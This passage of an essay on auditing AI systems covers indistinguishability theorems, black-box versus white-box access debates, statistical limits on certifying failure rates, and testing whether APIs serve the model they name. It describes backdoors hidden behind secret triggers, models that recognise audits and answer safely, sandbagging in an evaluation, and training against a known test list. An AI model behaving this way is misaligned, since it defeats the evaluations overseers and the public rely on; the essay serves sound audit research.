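| Time to sample a case from Nature | Polynomial, for a fixed k | Exponential |
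| Predictors that cannot pass | Those faster than N^(αk) steps by more than logarithmic factors | Those that run in polynomial time |

Theorem 6 uses a milder assumption than Theorem 5 but gives a weaker result. In Theorem 6, Nature's outcomes take exponential time to compute, and the tolerance has to shrink as the records get longer. In Theorem 5, Nature is reasonably easy to simulate, and the tolerance stays the same however large the networks become.

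Suppose both auditors examine the same population, using a ladder that goes up to 30-cliques, so that ε is 1/3000. If the best known clique-counting algorithms are optimal, as some researchers conjecture, a predictor needs at least about N^20 steps to pass the tests of the auditor with queries, although each of her tests takes only about N³ steps. For an auditor with only sample access and tests of about N³ gates, a predictor of about nine million times N³ gates is enough, up to a constant factor. With N = 1,000, the two predictors need roughly 10^60 steps and 10^16 gates. Steps measure running time and gates measure circuit size, but Dwork and colleagues point out that a similar lower bound holds for circuits if clique counting requires large circuits. The smaller predictor passes every test that the auditor with sample access can run, but it must fail at least one test that uses queries.

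Dwork and colleagues emphasise that this is unusual. In earlier work on indistinguishability, an imitation that passed simple tests was usually not much larger than the tests, whatever it imitated. When the tests have query access, some versions of Nature have no simple imitation that passes even simple tests.

The lower and upper bounds for oracle access do not quite match. The exponent of N grows in proportion to 1/ε in the lower bound (Theorem 5, where ε is 1/(100k)) and to 1/ε² in the upper bound. The size a developer needs could lie anywhere in between.

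Theorem 5 also requires a much smaller tolerance than the 0.05 in the medical board example, since 1/(100k) is at most 0.01. A more careful proof might reduce the factor of 100, but the tolerance still could not exceed 1/k, because each distinguisher outputs 1 only on files from its own rung and so has an advantage of at most 1/k. A board with a tolerance of 0.05 would therefore overlook any fault confined to one rung of a ladder with 20 or more rungs.

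### Questions chosen before the case arrives

The auditor on the ladder chooses her questions after she has opened the file. Dwork and colleagues prove that this timing is essential. In their Proposition 2.5, the auditor can use the predictor only before any file arrives. She can ask any number of questions, base later questions on earlier answers, and do unlimited computation, but she must summarise what she learns in a note of t bits. She then loses access to the predictor and judges each file using the note and the forecast printed in the file. Dwork and colleagues call such auditors "lunchtime" distinguishers, after cryptographic attacks in which an intruder uses a machine while its owner is out at lunch.

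Any failure that a lunchtime auditor can find can also be found with sample access. There are only 2^t possible notes, and for each of her tests and each possible note, we can construct a sample-access test with that note built in. One of these tests contains the note she would actually have written, so it has exactly the same advantage as hers, and its circuit is no larger. A predictor that passes all the tests with built-in notes will therefore pass hers too.

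In the medical example, the board might run the program on a thousand invented patients, with and without smoking, and write down the average change in the forecast. It could then use this average while reading the files, which would make it a lunchtime auditor. If a member opens the file of a 70-year-old smoker and only then decides to submit the same record with smoking removed, the board has full oracle access.

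The ladder shows why a note written beforehand cannot replace questioning the predictor later. To check a file, the auditor needs the predictor's answers about the acquaintances of each person in that file's network. She cannot know in advance which of the roughly 10^131 possible networks among 30 people the file will contain, and no short note could hold the answers for all of them.

Advance queries can still help in practice, despite Proposition 2.5. A 20-bit note replaces about a million versions of each test, and a 100-bit note replaces about 10^30. An auditor with only records might have to try all of these versions to find the one that exposes the predictor, whereas the lunchtime auditor can use the note to choose it. The proposition also covers only tests that compare the program with Nature. A board can use a fixed list of queries, without any outcomes, to check whether the program's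 forecasts change when someone edits the patient's name.

The collapse to sample access also requires the forecast to be in the file. An auditor who has only the record, the outcome and her note is no better off than one with no access.

### Records, queries and code

Dwork and colleagues argue from the lower bounds that auditors of risk prediction tools, such as those that courts in the United States use, should get at least oracle access, "not simply historical predictions". They write that their result provides "the first scientific grounds" for this argument. They reason that, with the same amount of computation, an auditor who can query the tool may be able to run much stronger tests than one who receives only samples.

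The theorems support this argument in principle by proving that queries make an enormous difference for some populations. They do not show how much queries would add in an audit of an actual court's risk tool. The population in the proof is artificial, and the auditor's extra power comes from exact relations between the outcomes of different records. Dwork and colleagues do not claim that criminal defendants are related in this way. The argument also applies only to auditors with limited computing power, since an auditor with unlimited power does not need the forecasts.

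Under their assumptions, Dwork and colleagues prove a gap between sample access and oracle access, or in policy terms, between reading a file of past decisions and having black-box access. They do not prove a gap between oracle access and code access, so their theorems provide no evidence that white-box audits are stronger than black-box ones.

The lower bounds also apply to code access, because an auditor with the code and enough computing power can run the program and make the same queries. This shows only that code access is at least as demanding as oracle access for such an auditor. To prove a gap, we would need a population and a set of tests on the code that catch some predictor that passes every comparable test with queries. Dwork and colleagues give no such example.

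The larger upper bound for code access does not prove a gap either, because it guarantees only that a predictor of that size can pass. The bound also comes from giving the code-access distinguishers more computation as well as the code.

Code can even be less useful than queries if the auditor lacks the computing time to run it. In the ladder population, each query takes the auditor one step, while the developer's machine does the N^20 steps needed to answer it. An auditor with a budget of N^3 steps who received the same program as a file could not finish computing one forecast. She could benefit from the code only by reading it.

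## Translating the policy arguments into distinguishing tests

Dwork and colleagues prove a gap between auditors who read records and auditors who can query the system. Most of the policy dispute concerns the further step from queries to weights and code. Their method is still useful there because we can restate each position as a claim about which tests would catch which systems.

### The positions

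Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who can only query a system misses too much. The system accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so she has to guess which ones matter. Her guesses tend to miss failures that the usual test sets don't contain, such as backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour). The results can also mislead her, since a hiring tool may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination even though its internal reasoning is still biased. She can't study a chatbot's model separately from the filters around it, so if the chatbot refuses a dangerous request, she can't tell which of them caused the refusal. She can ask the chatbot for its reasons, but language models' explanations often don't match how they reached the answer.

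With the weights, the auditor can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, which is much more efficient than trial and error. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers first designed several of the most effective attacks on closed models using open models. The auditor can also examine what the model represents internally. If she suspects that a chatbot adapts its answers to the user's politics, queries only let her look for a pattern in those answers. With the weights, she can train a classifier on the model's activations. If the classifier can't tell whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal, she has stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't adapt its answers this way. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect and that thorough analysis of large models is an unsolved problem.

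Cen and Alur compare access to the trained model with access to the training data, the training procedure and the untrained architecture. They think all of these can reveal problems. For example, around 2017, Facebook's ranking formula gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, and the company's own data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An earlier audit of the formula might have made the company reconsider it. But the same data and procedure can produce models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness, depending on details such as the initial weights, so only the trained model gives an auditor evidence about the particular system that people will use.

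Black-box access is the least intrusive way to get that evidence, which is why Cen and Alur treat it as the minimum. The auditor can try situations that haven't occurred yet and reuse her tests when the developer changes the architecture. She can't learn from queries what the developers intended, whether they followed good practice or why they made particular design choices. Cen and Alur would add other information to answer such questions, but they think access to the entire training pipeline is often unnecessary.

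The argument about source code is older. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey et al., 2016; final version 2017), a law article, argues that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that automated decisions are fair. Even experts struggle to predict what a program will do from reading its code. Machine learning makes this harder, because the source code shows the learning method and not the rule learned from the data. Disclosure also doesn't show whether the authority used the published rule. A traveller pulled aside by airport security, for example, may still wonder whether the rule selected her or an official singled her out.

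Kroll and colleagues regard any analysis of a finished program, including testing, as incomplete, and they want designers to build in the evidence that an overseer will need. For example, an agency can use cryptography to commit to a rule before it makes any decisions, as if sealing the rule in an envelope, and later prove, without publishing everyone's data, that it followed the rule. They work this out for the US State Department's diversity visa lottery.

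In 2021, Google lobbied the European Union on a draft of its AI Act, stating that there would always be better ways, such as input/output auditing, to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues, who report the statement, call it unsubstantiated. After the act became law, the industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) asked the EU to remove its provisions on source code access, and another association, Bitkom (2025), listed them among the provisions it considered unnecessary.

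The dispute moved on to weights in March 2026, when the European Commission published draft rules for its own evaluations of general-purpose models. The draft would let the Commission request the weights, the hosting infrastructure and any access that the company's employees have. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, supports these powers in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), on the grounds that tests through an application programming interface (API) can't identify some systemic risks. It also wants evaluators to test models with and without their safeguards.

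CCIA Europe (2026), an association of computer, communications and internet companies, calls the draft's access powers disproportionate. It wants the Commission to rely on documents first, then on an API if those are insufficient, and to treat anything deeper as a last resort. BSA, an association of software companies, objects that the draft doesn't tie the scope of access to the stated purpose of the evaluation. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access might be suitable for a minor update, grey-box access for a significant rise in a model's capabilities, and white-box access for a step change in capabilities or when the decision to release the model depends on the evaluation.

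### Matching the terms to the levels

| Policy term | What the auditor has | Nearest level in the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of historical data | Past cases, each with the system's prediction and the real outcome | Sample access |
| Black-box access | The freedom to run the system on inputs of her choice | Oracle access |
| Grey-box access | Queries and some internal information, such as probabilities or activations | None; it lies between oracle access and code access |
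| White-box access | The architecture and weights, which she can run and modify | Code access |
| Outside-the-box access | Training data, documentation, results of internal tests | None; the nearest idea is an enriched representation |

These matches are only approximate. A file of past cases gives sample access only if it contains real outcomes. An employer's records show which applicants the tool selected, but not how well the rejected applicants would have done the job.

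Black-box access equals oracle access only if the auditor chooses the inputs. Cen and Alur define black-box access that way, but they also apply the term to someone who only observes the ratings that a hiring tool gives to job applicants. In the theory, that person has at most sample access. A chatbot's answer also contains less information than an oracle's, because it is one randomly drawn piece of text rather than a probability. An auditor who wants to know within one percentage point how often a chatbot refuses a certain request may have to send the request about 9,600 times. An auditor who can see the model's probabilities is therefore closer to having an oracle in this respect, although policy writers would call her access grey-box.

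"Source code" is the most misleading term. Kroll and colleagues use it to mean the program a developer wrote, which for a machine-learning system excludes the learned weights. An auditor who has only this program can't run the trained model, so she has less than code access. Arguments about source code and arguments about weights therefore concern different things.

Outside-the-box information has no level of its own. Dwork and colleagues do consider *enriched representations*, in which the board learns more about each patient. They point out that a record can identify someone uniquely and still leave out what matters, as a genome identifies nearly everyone but doesn't determine whether they will repay a loan. Data on the people a system judges would fit this idea, but training logs and safety reports would not, because they describe the system itself.

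For documents about the system, the "lunchtime" auditor, who keeps only a note from her earlier queries, is a closer parallel. A document that the developer wrote before the auditor opened any files serves the same purpose as her note, so a set of tests, one for each possible text, would again catch any predictor that she could catch with the real document. But a single page of text is about 16,000 bits long, and nobody could run 2^16,000 tests. With the document, the auditor knows which one to run. Casper and colleagues make the same argument in practical terms when they write that contextual information helps auditors target their tests.

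### Comparing acceptable and unacceptable systems

The theory tests whether an auditor can tell real files from simulated ones, but safety audits usually have no real files. The medical board can compare forecasts with actual survival, whereas no real file shows how a chatbot should have answered a request for help with a weapon. The theory also gives the auditor the same predictor whether her file is real or simulated. If she finds a backdoor in the code, she finds it in both cases, so the discovery alone doesn't help her tell the files apart and has an advantage of zero. A safety auditor would still regard the backdoor as the most important result of the audit.

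She therefore needs a different pair of sources, an acceptable system and an unacceptable one. The hypothesis test that Cen and Alur describe provides them. They write a requirement as a function g and call a system f compliant if g(f) ≤ 0. If the rule is that a chatbot may comply with at most 1 percent of dangerous requests, g(f) is the chatbot's compliance rate minus 0.01. A test outputs 1 if it concludes that the system is non-compliant. Its *false positive rate* is the probability that it outputs 1 on a compliant system, and its *true positive rate* is the probability that it does so on a non-compliant one. For any two such systems, the difference between these rates is the test's advantage:

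advantage = true positive rate − false positive rate

For example, an auditor might send 300 randomly chosen dangerous requests and reject the chatbot if it complies with seven or more. She would wrongly reject a chatbot that complies with exactly 1 percent of such requests about 3 percent of the time. She would catch one that complies with 4 percent about 96 percent of the time, so her advantage in distinguishing the two is about 0.92. If the chatbot complies with 2 percent of requests, twice the limit, she catches it only about 39 percent of the time, and her advantage falls to 0.36.

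Cen and Alur say an auditor has to specify four things: the evidence, the decision rule, the tolerance and the model. In this example, the evidence is the 300 replies and the rule is to reject at seven. The tolerance is the highest false positive rate she accepts. If it is 5 percent, seven is the lowest threshold she can use, because a threshold of six would wrongly reject a chatbot at the 1 percent limit about 8 percent of the time. The model is the set of assumptions that connect the evidence to the claim. Here, it assumes that the 300 requests are a random sample of the requests the limit is meant to cover. If she draws them from a list her colleagues made up, the percentages describe that list and may not apply to other requests.

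Cen and Alur also warn about repeated audits. An auditor who checks 20 independent requirements, each with a false positive rate of 5 percent, has a 64 percent chance of raising at least one false alarm against a system that meets them all.

An auditor with the weights can run every test that uses only queries, provided that she has the computing power, so her best test for telling the two systems apart is never worse than the best query-only test. How much better it is depends on the two systems. The theorems of Dwork and colleagues compare real with simulated outcomes, so we can't apply their bounds or their proven gap here.

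### What the theory says about each position

Cen and Alur's argument that audits need at least black-box access translates best into a distinguishing test. Suppose a developer trains two models on the same data with the same procedure, and only one meets the requirement. An auditor who sees only the data and the procedure receives identical evidence for both models. Her test outputs 1 with the same probability for each, so its advantage is exactly zero, however much computing power she has. This argument does not rely on unproven assumptions about computational hardness. It fails only if she also sees every random choice made in training, because she could then retrain the exact model and would effectively have the weights.

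Dwork and colleagues also conclude that auditors need at least query access, but they compare queries with historical predictions rather than with training materials. Cen and Alur's view that queries are sometimes enough also holds up. New York's law on hiring tools concerns selection rates, which an auditor who knows the distribution of applicants can estimate by sampling, without knowing how the tool reached its decisions.

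We can restate the position of Casper and colleagues this way: a feasible test that uses the weights can tell some unacceptable systems from acceptable ones when no feasible test that uses queries can. The theory of outcome indistinguishability neither proves this nor rules it out. It is also a poor tool for studying the failures that worry them most, because it averages over files. A backdoor that makes a predictor's forecasts wrong on one file in a million gives a distinguisher an advantage of at most one in a million, so a predictor could contain such a backdoor and still be indistinguishable under code access at any realistic tolerance.

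Casper and colleagues write that nobody can guarantee anything about a black-box system from a finite number of queries without further assumptions. This is compatible with Cen and Alur's approach, in which those assumptions are the model.

Google's statement is too strong if "source code" includes everything needed to run the system. An auditor with enough computing power could then run all the input/output tests herself, so these tests could not always be better than access to the code. Google would be right about an auditor who lacks the computing power to run the system, or one who receives the program without the weights, though the second case is no argument against giving auditors the weights.

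The theory partly supports Kroll and colleagues' claim that code is insufficient, because what an auditor gains from code depends on how much computation she can do with it. Their question about whether the authority used the published rule is harder to translate, because all four levels assume that the auditor examines the predictor that produced the forecasts. She can test this assumption by running the disclosed program on stored cases and comparing the results with the recorded decisions. If 300 randomly chosen cases all match, she can be 95 percent confident that the authority departed from the program in at most about 1 percent of cases. This test works only if the stored inputs are genuine and the program uses no randomness. For a lottery, she would also need proof that nobody picked the random numbers afterwards, which Kroll and colleagues' proposed redesign would provide.

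CCIA Europe's order of preference is mainly an argument about cost. The theory measures what an auditor can detect, not the value of a trade secret. But it suggests that documents will rarely settle a question about behaviour, because two systems with the same documentation may behave differently. BSA's demand that access be linked to purpose fits the theory better, since the access an auditor needs depends on the claim she is checking. For some claims, however, this link could lead to more access.

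The Future of Life Institute relies partly on an evaluation of OpenAI's model o3 by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR reported that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning the model could have underperformed on purpose. The institute concludes that METR could not have detected this without access to the model's internal reasoning. But Charnock and colleagues count an auditor who can read a model's written reasoning as black-box. If the institute means this written reasoning, the example supports giving auditors that text but shows little about access to weights.

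### What a pass means

In the theory, a pass is always relative to a class of distinguishers and a tolerance ε. Casper and colleagues similarly ask auditors to disclose their access and methods, because readers can't interpret a result without them. This also applies to white-box tests. If a classifier can't detect the user's politics in a chatbot's activations, the information may be absent or the classifier may be too weak. To interpret the result, we need to know how powerful the classifier was and how much data it had.

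A tolerance that seems strict may also allow many failures once a system is in wide use. A chatbot that complies with 2 percent of dangerous requests passes the 300-request audit about 61 percent of the time. If it receives 10,000 such requests a day, it complies with about 200 of them.

A predictor can also pass every efficient test and still be wrong, like a program that forecasts a 0.5 chance of survival for every patient when half are certain to survive and half are certain to die. A board could read the program's single line of code, understand it completely, and still be unable to show that it is wrong about any patient. A new blood marker that separates the two halves would let the board refute it with a small sample. Dwork and colleagues note that such information may sometimes be easy to collect. In a case like this, a regulator would gain more from better data about patients than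 from access to the weights.

### Systems built to pass the test

In the theory, the developer can know the whole class of distinguishers before building the predictor. This is harmless because a developer who trains against the tests in the correction loop of Dwork and colleagues ends up with better forecasts.

Suppose an auditor uses a fixed list of 1,000 dangerous requests and the developer obtains it. The developer can train the chatbot to refuse those requests and leave its other behaviour unchanged. The test then has no advantage in distinguishing this chatbot from a safe one, although other auditors could easily tell them apart. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know about black-box tests can change a model's outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. To prevent this, the auditor can draw new requests at random after the developer has submitted the final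 system.

New requests won't help if the provider can recognise the auditor's queries and treat them differently. The Future of Life Institute supports a provision in the Commission's draft that would let the Commission make providers switch off any logging that could track its evaluation, arguing that providers could otherwise watch the tests and adapt the model's behaviour. CCIA Europe replies that providers need logs for cybersecurity and to meet other legal duties, and it proposes confidentiality commitments and controlled test environments instead. BSA adds that, without logs, a provider can't check what the evaluators did with their access.

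Switching off the logs would stop a company from watching the evaluation, but a model could still tell from the questions that it is being tested. Cen and Alur write that the results of black-box audits are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice, but they also list protection against manipulation as a possible concern for auditors. Their guarantee holds only if the system that answers the auditor behaves the same way for everyone else, as the theory assumes its oracle does.

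### What carries over to language models

Some of this framework applies to language models without any change. We can still compute a test's advantage on an acceptable and an unacceptable chatbot, and the argument that shared training material gives an advantage of zero also holds. The original theory applies directly in one case, when a model answers factual questions and gives a probability that each answer is correct. The model is then a predictor of its own correctness, and the auditor can check its answers to get real outcomes to compare with those probabilities.

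Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove an indistinguishability theorem for text written by a language model. In their version, the real source is the model's training distribution of documents. The judge sees the beginning of a document and the next k tokens (words or parts of words), which come either from the document or from the model. The theorem covers recurrent neural networks, an older design than the transformers behind most current chatbots. A developer who minimises the model's error in predicting the next token can, with a probability of at least 0.9, obtain a model that no judge up to a given size can tell from the training distribution with an advantage above ε.

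The proof resembles that correction loop. If some judge had an advantage of α, we could use it to adjust the model's probabilities and reduce the average prediction error per token by at least α²/(4k), where k is the window length in tokens. For a window of 20 tokens and an advantage of 0.1, that is 0.000125. A slightly larger network could contain the judge and make this adjustment. If the developer trains that larger network and its error is not lower by at least that amount, no such judge exists, so the developer can rule one out without searching for it.

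The theorem guarantees a model of moderate size that is extremely slow. For the same window and a tolerance of 0.1, its size is about four million times the judge's, ignoring constant factors, and its running time could be around 10^14,600 times the judge's. The difference in running time matters because text can be much easier to check than to write. A judge can quickly multiply two proposed prime factors to check whether they give the number in the prompt, but finding the factors of a large number may be infeasible. A model fast enough to be useful may therefore still fail a simple judge's tests.

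The judges in Cao and Vempala read text but never see the model's probabilities, submit their own prompts or inspect its weights, which corresponds to no access, the lowest of the four levels. The theorem therefore doesn't show what black-box or white-box access would add for a language model. The size bounds and the proven gap for predictors don't show this either, and they are only an analogy for chatbots.

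Even a perfect pass would not show that a model is safe, because the theorem compares it with its training text. To pass, a model trained on documents containing weapons instructions would have to produce such instructions as often as the documents do. If the developer then taught it to refuse, a judge could easily distinguish its output from the training text by the refusals.

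## What query access can and cannot certify

Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot 1,000 dangerous requests, chosen at random from a large collection, and the chatbot refuses all of them. She can calculate an upper limit on how often it fails to refuse, but she can't conclude that it always refuses.

### What a clean run proves

Let p be the chatbot's true failure rate on the collection. If the auditor chooses each request independently, the chance that n requests in a row produce no failure is (1 − p)^n. When p is large, such a clean run would be a fluke. The auditor therefore rules out every value of p for which a clean run has a chance below 5 percent. The largest value that remains satisfies

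(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 clean queries, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3 percent, and after 10,000 it is 0.03 percent. If the true rate is above the limit, the auditor had at most a 5 percent chance of seeing a clean run. This doesn't mean that this chatbot has a 95 percent chance of being below the limit, because that would also depend on how common bad chatbots are. For 99 percent confidence, the limit after n clean queries is 4.6/n. A single failure raises the 95 percent limit to about 4.7/n, or 0.47 percent for 1,000 queries, so an auditor can still bound the failure rate after one bad answer.

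We can also solve the formula for the number of queries needed to see a rare failure. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a failure that occurs once in 1,000 queries. An auditor needs 1,000 queries on average to see it, and 2,996 are enough for a 95 percent chance.

| Clean queries | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Chance of meeting a one-in-a-million failure |
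|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 95% |

An audit of 10,000 queries has only about a 1 percent chance of finding a one-in-a-million failure, while a service that answers ten million requests a day would produce about ten of them daily. Auditors can also study such failures using access to a model's internals, and *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) uses this access to bound the risk for individual prompts.

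The limit of 3/n depends on conditions that an audit can easily violate. If the 1,000 requests are really 100 scenarios with ten rephrasings each, and the chatbot treats all rephrasings of a scenario alike, the auditor has only 100 independent tests and a limit of 3 percent. She also has to recognise failures. If she uses a second program to grade the answers and it misses half of the harmful ones, the limit doubles.

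The most important condition is that the limit applies only to the collection she sampled from. Suppose 1 percent of the public's requests are in a language missing from the collection. The chatbot could fail on all of them, so its failure rate for the public could be slightly above 1 percent, even though 10,000 clean queries gave a limit of 0.03 percent. The auditor can extend her limit to the public if she knows how much the two sets of requests differ. If no kind of request is more than ten times as common among the public as in her collection, the public's failure rate is at most ten times the collection's, so the limit for the public is 0.3 percent.

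### Claims about every input

Some rules allow no failures. For example, a regulator might require that a loan tool never give anyone a risk score above 0.9. Even if every tested input passes, an auditor can't certify that the tool meets this rule without an assumption about the untested inputs. The same is true of the cap on worst-case harm that Cen and Alur formalise.

Smoothness is one such assumption. Suppose the tool uses two numbers, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the score never changes by more than the larger of the changes in the two numbers. The auditor picks ten values for each number (0.05, 0.15, and so on up to 0.95) and queries all 100 combinations. Every possible applicant is then within 0.05 of some tested one in each number, so if no tested score exceeds 0.85, no applicant can have a score above 0.9. The auditor has certified this limit for infinitely many inputs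 with 100 queries, but with ten numbers instead of two, the same grid would need ten billion.

Smoothness is itself a claim about every input, so queries can refute it but can't certify it. The auditor has to justify it with other evidence, such as the design of the tool. Smoothness is also hard to state for a chatbot, where changing one word can turn a harmless request into a dangerous one.

The auditor can also rely on knowing what family of models the system belongs to. Suppose she knows that a lender accepts everyone above a single cutoff on a credit score from 300 to 850. She can find the cutoff with ten queries by halving the range each time, which tells her the lender's answer for every score. If the lender secretly rejects everyone with a score of exactly 612, she will probably miss it, because she tests only ten scores and infers the rest from the assumption of a single cutoff.

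In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) study a regulator who wants to know how much a tool's acceptance rates differ between two groups. The regulator knows the population and the family of possible models but not which model the company uses. Random sampling needs on the order of 1/ε² queries to estimate the difference to within ε, whatever the model. Because she knows the family, the regulator can use fewer queries by choosing ones that rule out as many of these models as possible. She can stop as soon as the remaining models have nearly the same difference in acceptance rates, even if she still doesn't know which one the company uses.

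How many queries this saves depends on the model family. Yan and Zhang almost completely solve the case of linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a cutoff. If the features in each group follow a normal distribution, the regulator needs about d or 1/ε² queries, whichever is smaller, where d is the number of features and ε is the precision. No method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. For 20 features and a precision of one percentage point, random sampling needs on the order of 10,000 queries, while their procedure needs roughly 550 per group. However, some of these queries describe people about 100,000 standard deviations from the average, which a company would almost certainly notice.

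Yan and Zhang prove that the advantage can disappear for very rich families. In the worst case, the regulator again needs about 1/ε² queries, so random sampling is close to optimal. Large neural networks form a very rich family, so knowing only that a system is one of them does not guarantee that the regulator can use substantially fewer queries.

They also show that finding the best sequence of queries is computationally intractable in general, but they give a more practical algorithm that comes close to the best. Their published program handles only two groups, so *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026), which uses it as a baseline, could not run it on a credit dataset with more groups. That paper measures the burden of an audit by the number of individual predictions the auditor sees, because someone could use the predictions to copy the model.

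### Searching for failures

An auditor can use each answer to choose her next question instead of sampling at random. If a chatbot refuses a request but gives away part of the answer, she can follow up on that part. Casper and colleagues list several methods that need only queries, including attacks written by hand, automated searches and attacks that work on other models. One success refutes the claim that the chatbot never complies with dangerous requests.

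When a search finds nothing, the auditor can't use the 3/n bound, because the queries were not a random sample. She can report that a particular method found nothing in 10,000 attempts. Like a pass relative to a class of distinguishers, this result applies only to the method and its budget. A better method might succeed on its first attempt.

Srivastava proves that, in the worst case, adaptive search is no better than random sampling. The proof uses a model that is safe except on certain trigger inputs. A random function picks the triggers, so each input has the same small probability ε of being one, and the auditor learns nothing from a safe answer about whether any other input is a trigger. Whatever m queries she chooses, her chance of hitting a trigger is at most m × ε. With 10,000 queries and one trigger per million inputs, that chance is at most 1 percent, about the same as with random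 sampling.

Srivastava constructs this model to be as hard to audit as possible and doesn't claim that trained models usually behave this way. Failures of real systems often have something in common, which is why searches find them. But an auditor can't tell from the answers she receives which kind of system she has, so she can't treat an unsuccessful search as a guarantee.

Searching for weak points can also distort estimates of how often a chatbot complies with dangerous requests. If an auditor gets 40 harmful answers in 500 attempts this way, the overall rate may not be 8 percent, because she kept asking where the chatbot was weak. She can search first to refute claims about the worst case, then estimate the rate from a fresh random sample.

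### When the public meets a different system

So far we have assumed that the system answers the auditor as it would answer anyone else. But the distribution of behaviour the auditor samples can differ from the one the public encounters, because the public sends different inputs, because the system recognises the auditor, or because the company changes the system after the audit.

Srivastava analyses the first case. Suppose that a model's triggers make up one in 100,000 of the auditor's random queries but 10 percent of the public's requests. If the auditor sends 10,000 queries, she has a 90 percent chance of seeing no trigger. In that case, her results fit equally well with a model that has no triggers and a failure rate 10 percentage points lower, so any estimate she reports must be wrong by at least five points for one of the two models. By Srivastava's theorem, the average error is at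 least 2.3 points for at least one of the models, however the auditor calculates her estimate. Yet a run with no failures would have given her an upper limit of 0.03 percent on the failure rate.

The theorem assumes that the two models behave identically on every input that is not a trigger. If the unsafe model also gives slightly odd answers on other inputs, an auditor might catch it sooner. Srivastava tries to extend the bounds to triggers whose effects are only partly visible, but the formula for adaptive auditors is wrong because it falls to zero when the effect is fully visible, where it should match the main theorem.

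Srivastava shows that it can be infeasible for an auditor to find the triggers that the public meets, even if she can choose any input, when the unsafe behaviour responds only to inputs that someone with a secret key can produce. The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse without the key, which is a standard but unproven assumption in cryptography. It also requires that the auditor can't compute the function used, since she could then produce triggers at will.

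In the second case, the system detects the audit. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this for years, reducing their emissions when the software detected a laboratory test. If a system detects every audit query and answers it safely, the auditor gets the same answers a safe system would give. Her distinguishing advantage is therefore zero, however many queries she sends.

If the system recognises only some of the auditor's queries, we can correct the limit. Let q be the share of queries that it treats like ordinary requests, and suppose that whether it recognises a query is independent of whether it would fail on it. A clean run of n queries then gives a limit of 3/(q × n). If the system recognises 90 percent of the queries, 10,000 clean queries count as only 1,000, and the limit rises from 0.03 to 0.3 percent. But the auditor can't learn q from a clean run, because a system that recognises every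 query would also produce one. Measures such as switching off the provider's logs make it more plausible that q is close to 1.

Yan and Zhang study the third case, in which the company replaces the model after the audit. They assume the new model comes from the same family and answers the regulator's earlier questions the same way. They call an audit *manipulation-proof* if its estimate stays within ε of the truth for every such replacement.

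A manipulation-proof audit can require far more queries than an ordinary one. In one example, a tool always rejects the members of one group and may accept or reject the members of another in any pattern. The regulator wants to know the difference in acceptance rates to within 25 percentage points. If the second group has 10,000 members, a random sample of about 24 gives her a 90 percent chance of getting that estimate, and she would need no more for a group of ten million. For a manipulation-proof audit, she must query at least half of the 10,000, because the company is free to change its decision about everyone she didn't ask about.

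The auditor can avoid this burden if she has another way to stop the company from switching models. The cryptographic commitments that Kroll and colleagues propose would make a later change detectable. A regulator could also repeat a small random audit unannounced.

Systems also change without any intent to deceive. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) notes that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, and that at the peak they affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. An accurate audit from before the bugs would have been out of date a few weeks later.

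### Does an API serve the model it names?

Many companies sell access to the same language model. A provider can save money by compressing the model or answering some requests with a cheaper one, and its customers see only the output text. Queries are well suited to checking for this because the auditor doesn't need to know what a good answer looks like. She only has to compare samples from the provider's API with samples from a reference copy of the model, which she can run herself if the developer has published the weights.

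*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced this form of audit. The auditor sends the same prompts to the API and the reference model, with about ten samples per prompt, and counts the positions where two answers have the same token. If the API serves the reference model, an answer from the API and one from the reference agree as often, on average, as two answers from the same source. If answers from different sources agree less often, the models differ. To decide how large a gap is suspicious, the auditor simulates many audits in which both samples come from the reference.

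Gao and colleagues tested this method on 25 prompts, each an instruction to continue a paragraph from Wikipedia. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, it had a median *power* of 77.4 percent, meaning it detected a typical alteration in about three out of four audits. The alterations included compressing the weights to a lower precision and adding a hidden statistical mark to the text. The method was much weaker when the only change was to store the weights with 16 bits per number instead of 32. It almost always detected when one model had been replaced by another, except within Meta's Llama family, where the power was around 75 percent for some pairs.

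They then audited 31 commercial endpoints (an endpoint is one model offered by one provider) that claimed to serve Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta published, even though the auditors accepted both 16-bit and 32-bit versions. Some were as far from the published weights as a different model would have been. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that the team did not share the work with any provider before publication.

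A pass doesn't prove the two models are identical, because the test only compares how often each token appears in each position. If one model answers "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability, and another answers "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability, both say "yes" half the time in each position, so the test can't tell them apart. A test that compared whole answers would easily distinguish them, but Gao and colleagues chose the simpler comparison because it detects the usual alterations with far fewer samples.

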